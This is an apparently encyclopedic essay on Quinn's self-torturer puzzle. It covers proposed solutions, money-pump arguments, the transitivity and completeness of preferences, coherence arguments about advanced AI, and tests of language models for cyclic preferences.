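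Barry's case is harder for orthodox theory to explain. The theory may well imply that he should take the $100,000 if his pain is still mild, but it implies that he should refuse if the pain is severe enough. Its defender then has to say that the harm seems negligible only because Barry can't feel it. People who don't believe in unnoticed pain will see this as a strong reason to prefer Tenenbaum and Raffman's view.

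### Judging a step by the whole climb

White also accepts Non-Segmentation, but offers the man a rule he can apply each week. He may take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable for him to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted one. The rule avoids White's objection to Quinn's solution.

White borrows a proposal from Erik Carlson to say which plans are reasonable. The man should plan to stop at the highest setting that he prefers to every lower setting. If some of these preferences are unclear, he should fall back on widely spaced settings, as in Quinn's filtered series.

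This leads to nearly the same choice as the orthodox rule. Suppose the man judges the pain correctly when two settings are at least 51 steps apart, and treats closer settings as equally painful. With the costs in the original illustration, the highest setting he prefers to every lower one is 275. He would reject 276 because he prefers 225 to it. Stopping at 275 instead of 250 costs him $12,500, or 1% of what he could have gained.

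The disagreement is about why the self-torturer should stop. White holds him responsible for the whole climb. When he moves from setting 399 to 400, he also completes a climb from 0 to 400, which he must be able to defend. White finds the same pattern in promises. Suppose you promise to bring home some milk, go to the pub first, and then find the nearest shop closed. The longer walk to another shop might normally excuse you, but not here, because you brought the inconvenience on yourself.

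Past choices matter in the milk case partly because you owe the milk to someone else, but the self-torturer has made no promise to anyone. Suppose another man is at setting 799 because of an accident, has the same money and pain as the self-torturer at that setting, and gets a single offer to move to 800. Their futures are alike in every respect that either cares about, yet under White's rule the self-torturer should refuse and the other man may accept. White acknowledges that this conflicts with the usual advice to ignore sunk costs.

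The rule is also less helpful to a man who realizes at 600 that he has gone too far. In the illustration, his next step costs $24,020, so under orthodox theory he should stop at once. White thinks the plans the man could have made at 0 may no longer be relevant once he has passed every reasonable stopping point, though plans he could have made later might be. But if 601 really is better than 600, a new plan to go up a few more steps looks as sensible at 600 as it did at 0.

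Chrisoula Andreou (2015), in *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, looks for the mistake in a different kind of judgement. If the man's preferences are cyclic, he will like some other setting more wherever he stops, so stopping at a less preferred setting is no special failure. Ending at 1000 is worse because his life there is terrible, when he could have had a good one. "Terrible" and "good" appraise an option by itself, and Andreou argues that instrumental rationality has to answer to such appraisals as well as to preferences between options. Ending at 1000 can therefore be irrational even if his preferences are cyclic.

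This explains what is wrong with going to the top, without faulting any single preference. It gives less guidance on where to stop, because "good" and "terrible" are vague too, and among the good settings the self-torturer still prefers each one to the one below it. An orthodox theorist can also treat the appraisals as rough estimates of utility. If some settings are good and others terrible, there seems to be a fact about how well off each one leaves him, and the argument for a harmful step depends on such a fact.

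Portmore accepts that advancing always serves the man's preferences better than staying put, but denies that the man always ought to advance. Portmore thinks nobody ought to do something they can do only by responding badly to their reasons. He imagines Quintin, who has resolved to stop at setting 50 and has now reached it. Quintin could knock the dial to 51 by accident, but he can't control accidents, so that can't be what he ought to do. He could also turn it on purpose, after reconsidering his resolution because he wants another $10,000. But he made the resolution to resist exactly that temptation, and nothing relevant has changed. Drawing on work by Richard Holton, Portmore considers it irrational to reconsider a resolution for such a reason.

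This explains how a plan can bind a man who would do better by breaking it, which Quinn's planning solution did not. Portmore also concedes that if Quintin could take a pill that would cause him to move to 51, he should take it, because he would prefer the result. But if someone offered him such a pill every week, the same preferences would favour taking each one, and he would end up at 1000. He could protect himself by resolving in advance to refuse the pills, but only if he had thought of them. A man who never made any resolution has no such protection, although Portmore can say that he ought to have made one. On the orthodox view, the man's reason to refuse the step from 800 to 801 doesn't depend on any resolution, because the step does him more harm than $10,000 can make up for.

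## Money pumps and whether capable agents must have transitive preferences

The self-torturer looks like an easy victim for a money pump. At setting 1000, he would return his $10 million and pay, say, $1,000 more to get back to 0. He would then prefer 1 to 0 and could start again. After three rounds he would have lost $3,000 and spent more than 57 years on the device.

Quinn's puzzle forbids turning the dial down, so the pump needs an exploiter who can lower the setting. A shorter cycle also makes the pump easier to follow. Suppose again that the pain at setting n is as bad for the man as losing 20n² dollars, and that he treats settings fewer than 51 steps apart as equally painful. He prefers 350 to 300 and 400 to 350, because each move brings $500,000 and he detects no extra pain. But he can feel the difference between 300 and 400, and he prefers 300, which leaves him better off by the equivalent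 of $400,000.

### Foresight and the upfront pump

Suppose this man is at 400. An exploiter offers to move him to 300, then from 300 to 350, and then from 350 back to 400 for a $100 fee. Each move includes the matching change in his earnings. If he judges each offer alone, he accepts all three and ends up where he began, $100 poorer.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the axioms of expected utility theory with arguments of this kind, but it doesn't rely on this version because it fails if the man knows all the offers in advance. He can then reason backwards from the last. He would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would eventually take him to 400 minus the fee. He prefers 300 to that, so he would refuse the second. He can therefore accept the first offer and stay at 300, having paid nothing.

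Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump asks for the fee first. The man again starts at 400, and accepting any offer ends the dealings.

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | He stays at 400 and pays $100 | He gets the second offer |
| Second | He moves to 350 | He gets the third offer |
| Third | He moves to 300 | He stays at 400 and pays nothing |

He would accept the third offer, because he prefers 300 to 400. He would also accept the second, because refusing it would take him to 300 and he prefers 350. He therefore accepts the first, because refusing it would take him to 350 and he prefers 400 even after paying $100. This time he loses money because of his foresight, since he pays for a setting he could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

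Reasoning backwards can be suspect when it requires someone to predict what he would choose after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson's pump avoids this because the recommended choice always ends the series. The argument assumes only that the man stays rational, and expects to, at points he can reach without choosing irrationally.

Gustafsson extends the pump to cycles of any length, so it also works on Quinn's original self-torturer. Suppose he is at 1000 and can first pay a small fee to stay there. If he refuses, he can move to 999 or wait for an offer of 998, and so on down to 0. He would accept the last offer, since he prefers 0 to 1000. But one offer earlier he would take 1 instead of 0, and one before that he would take 2 instead of 1. By the same reasoning, he would accept the first offer and end up at 999. He prefers 1000 to 999, so he pays to stay in agony when he could have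 reached 0 by waiting for the last offer.

This pump also requires the man to break Quinn's rule against turning the dial down, so following the rule would protect his money. But that wouldn't show that his preferences are reasonable. On Gustafsson's view, preferences are irrational in every situation if there is even one possible situation, however unlikely, where they would force someone to pay for what he could have kept for free.

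The man could also avoid the money pump by being resolute, which means planning to refuse all three offers and keeping to the plan. Gustafsson replies that if the man keeps to the plan while preferring to depart from it, he acts against a preference that already takes account of everything he cares about. If he instead changes his preferences to fit the plan, he has given up his cyclic preferences, which is what the argument was meant to show he should do. And if he values keeping the plan for its own sake, he lets a past decision influence him after the reasons for it no longer apply.

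The reply to the man who acts against his preferences assumes that a choice should depend only on what he can still get. Quinn denied this when he said that a past decision could bind a person, so the money pump argument gives someone who accepts his solution little reason to change his mind. The argument is much harder to resist for someone who defends cyclic preferences but thinks a rational person always does what he now prefers.

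The money pump argument also doesn't show which preference is faulty. Gustafsson's own example is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. She prefers less sugar when she tastes no difference, and otherwise prefers the sweeter cup. Her preferences form a cycle with the same structure as the self-torturer's, and the argument implies that both cycles are irrational. Huemer's claim about unnoticed pain does help identify the faulty preference, since it implies that moving from 300 to 350 leaves the self-torturer $150,000 worse off.

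### Preferred and better

A person can prefer something that is worse for him, so an argument that preferences shouldn't be cyclic doesn't show that "better than" is transitive. Muñoz notes in *Sources of Transitivity* that the money pump is the leading argument for transitivity in economics and decision theory, where the subject is rational preference, while ethicists argue about betterness itself.

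Huemer uses the simple three-trade pump against cycles of betterness too, and concludes that one of the judgements in the cycle must be false. But an agent who foresees the trades can avoid that pump. The argument also depends on the assumption that a person should prefer whatever is better, which a defender of cyclic betterness could reject.

His dominance argument, which involves no trades, starts from a series of pains devised by the philosopher Stuart Rachels. E1 is a year of the worst torture imaginable, E2 is two years of slightly less intense torture, and E3 is four years of pain slightly less intense still. The duration keeps doubling and the intensity keeps falling until E100, which is 2⁹⁹ years of barely noticeable discomfort. Most people judge each pain worse than the one before it, because it lasts twice as long and is only slightly milder. Yet they also judge E1 worse than E100.

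Huemer compares all the odd-numbered pains together with all the even-numbered ones.

- Start with the odd-numbered pains and replace E1 with E2, E3 with E4, and so on up to E99 with E100. Every replacement is for the worse, so the even-numbered collection is worse.
- Start with the even-numbered pains and replace E100 with E1, E2 with E3, E4 with E5, and so on up to E98 with E99. Every replacement is again for the worse, so the odd-numbered collection is worse.

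The two collections can't each be worse than the other. If E1 is not worse than E100, the second argument fails at its first replacement and the contradiction disappears. Elga's lottery over the dial uses a similar rearrangement, but of equal chances rather than the parts of a collection.

A version for the self-torturer uses 1,001 men, one at each setting from 0 to 1000, each with the money earned by that point. Everyone below 1000 moves up a step and receives $10,000. The man at 1000 goes back to 0 and gives up his $10 million, which exactly covers the payments. By Quinn's account, every man prefers his new position. But there is still one man at each setting, with the same money as the man who was there before. If Quinn's account only describes the men's preferences, this result is odd but consistent. If every man were also *better off*, everyone would have gained from a reshuffle that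 left the total pain and money unchanged.

The dominance argument assumes that a collection gets worse when each part gets worse, but this may not hold if the parts affect one another. For example, replacing each shoe in a pair with a better one makes the pair worse if the new shoes are different sizes. Huemer can reply that pains in separate lives don't interact like this, but the principle still needs a defence. Goodrich (2016), in *Mereological Dominance and the Logic of Better-Than*, calls the argument powerful but concludes that people who reject transitivity have a plausible response.

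In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2017) gives another argument against the reasoning behind such series. The same reasoning, applied to similar series that mix good and bad experiences, leads to conclusions more extreme than a failure of transitivity, so he thinks we should reject it.

Huemer also argues from the meaning of "better". To be better is to have more goodness, and how good a thing is doesn't depend on what it is compared with. Muñoz shows that this isn't quite enough to guarantee transitivity. Suppose three philosophers have fixed scores for depth, elegance and funniness. Dina has 10, 0 and 1, Ellie has 5, 2 and 0, and Fumi has 0, 1 and 2. If whoever scores higher on most dimensions is better, then Dina is better than Ellie, Ellie is better than Fumi, and Fumi is better than Dina.

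Muñoz doesn't recommend this majority rule, which ignores how large the differences are. The rule is particularly unsuited to the self-torturer's choice, because the question is how much pain he should accept for how much money.

Transitivity alone doesn't determine which judgement to give up, and Huemer gives up different ones in the two series. He keeps the comparison between the ends of the dial and rejects at least one step, whereas in Rachels's series he keeps the steps and rejects the comparison between the ends. He has good reason to treat them differently. The self-torturer can try settings 0 and 1000 in the same afternoon, but he can't feel the difference between adjacent settings. In Rachels's series, nobody can imagine 2⁹⁹ years of anything, so people's feelings about E100 are poor evidence of how bad it would be.

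### From money pumps to predictions about AI

Some writers on AI safety use money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro says that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility or be open to exploitation, by which he means losing resources with no benefit in return by the agent's own values. His simplest example is a circular preference. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a coherence argument, which holds that agents who violate the axioms of expected utility theory will make choices that are bad by their own standards.

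Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs the argument in terms of dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The premises are that agents who don't act as expected-utility maximisers are liable to pursue dominated strategies, and that sufficiently advanced AI systems won't pursue them. The conclusion is that such systems will act as expected-utility maximisers.

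Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the first claim. People usually cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, on which an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the lottery is identical. Continuity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C. The theorem doesn't mention losses or exploitation. Money-pump arguments have to connect these to violations of the axioms, and they rely on disputable assumptions.

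### Completeness and the vague stopping point

Quinn's puzzle challenges transitivity, so solving it does not defend the other axioms. The vague version of the self-torturer's bargain suggests how a reasonable man could violate completeness. If the cost of setting n is again vague between 19n² and 21n² dollars, the self-torturer is $10,000 better off at 260 than at 240 on the lowest figure and $10,000 worse off on the highest. He may then neither prefer one setting to the other nor be indifferent between them.

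The self-torturer has what philosophers call a preferential gap between the two settings. He prefers neither, and an extra $100 at either one doesn't decide the matter, as it would if he were indifferent. Thornley gives the example of someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still can't when the egg comes with an extra dollar. An agent with preferential gaps doesn't maximise expected utility, because numerical utilities would always rank the options or make them exactly equal.

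Thornley thinks Omohundro overlooked completeness and so confused transitivity with the absence of cycles. If someone prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C, their preferences contain no cycle but are not transitive.

A man with a gap in his preferences can lose money by trading carelessly. Suppose he is at setting 260 and can move to 240, then back to 260 for a fee of $100. Neither move goes against his preferences, but together they cost him $100. Thornley proposes that he never choose an option he likes less than one he has already turned down. Under this policy, the man refuses to pay to return to 260 once he has given it up. Refusing doesn't go against his preferences, because he doesn't prefer 260 minus $100 to 240.

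Gustafsson has a stronger money pump for completeness. In a version for this man, he starts at 260 and gets up to four offers, each made only if he refuses the one before. The offers are, in order, to stay at 260 for $100, to stay at 260 for $200, to move to 240 for free, and to move to 240 and pay $100. He might accept the fourth offer, so if he is cautious, he will accept the third. At the second offer, he might then choose either 240 or 260 minus $200. Refusing the first offer might therefore lead him to pay $200, so if he is cautious, he will accept it and pay $100.

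Thornley's policy stops this pump as well. Once the man has refused to move to 240 for free, he won't pay $100 to move there, so he can refuse every offer and keep 260. Gustafsson objects that the free move is no longer available by the last offer, and he sees nothing irrational in ignoring it. Their disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires. For predicting what AI agents will do, what matters is that an agent following Thornley's policy avoids the loss, whether or not rationality requires the policy.

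Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences doesn't, so an agent with incomplete preferences can still be money-pumped if some of its preferences are cyclic. Even with completeness, the argument for continuity, which Gustafsson calls almost a money-pump argument, shows only that an agent that violates continuity may pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in probability.

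### Would a capable agent avoid the losses?

A system that often lost money to money pumps would be a poor product, and its developers would have a reason to fix it. But immunity to every possible pump is a much stronger requirement. Gustafsson says his argument isn't meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to have bad effects. The likelihood of meeting a pump doesn't matter to his question, but it matters a great deal when predicting what preferences capable agents will have. An AI system might keep a harmless inconsistency because nobody can exploit it, or because removing it would take computation it could use better elsewhere.

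We might learn little about an AI system's behaviour from a correct prediction that it will maximise expected utility. Rohin Shah argues that any behaviour maximises some utility function. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs the argument, not all behaviour is goal-directed, so fitting some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. For example, a creature that only twitches maximises a utility function that values each twitch. Similarly, one could say that the self-torturer assigns high utility to turning the dial every Monday, and his climb to 1000 would then fit the theory.

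Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that such arguments are still a reason to expect pressure towards goals. An agent that cares about outcomes and notices that its choices waste what it values has a reason to become more consistent. This claim is more plausible than Omohundro's, but it describes only a tendency, whose strength depends on what the agent cares about and how much it loses by being inconsistent.

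If Huemer's answer to Quinn succeeds, the self-torturer is not an example of a fully reasonable agent with cyclic preferences. But Huemer attributes the man's cyclic preferences to an easy mistake about small differences. A capable AI system could make mistakes of that sort too, though whether it does is an empirical question.

### Testing language models for cycles

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked language models which of two described outcomes they preferred. They then sampled sets of three outcomes and checked whether the answers formed a cycle. Cycles were rarer in more capable models, and the largest models had them in fewer than 1% of the sets. Answering each question by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of the sets.

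A rate of cyclic preferences below 1% is compatible with preferences like the self-torturer's. The man who confuses settings fewer than 51 steps apart has cyclic preferences over only about 0.7% of all sets of three settings, because most sets contain no such pair. A better test for his mistake would use a long series of options with very small differences between neighbours and compare the first option with the last.

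Forced choices also can't show that a model's preferences are complete, since a model that must pick one of two options will do so even if it has a preferential gap between them. To look for gaps, an experimenter could find two options that a model picks equally often, improve one slightly, and see whether the model now reliably picks it.
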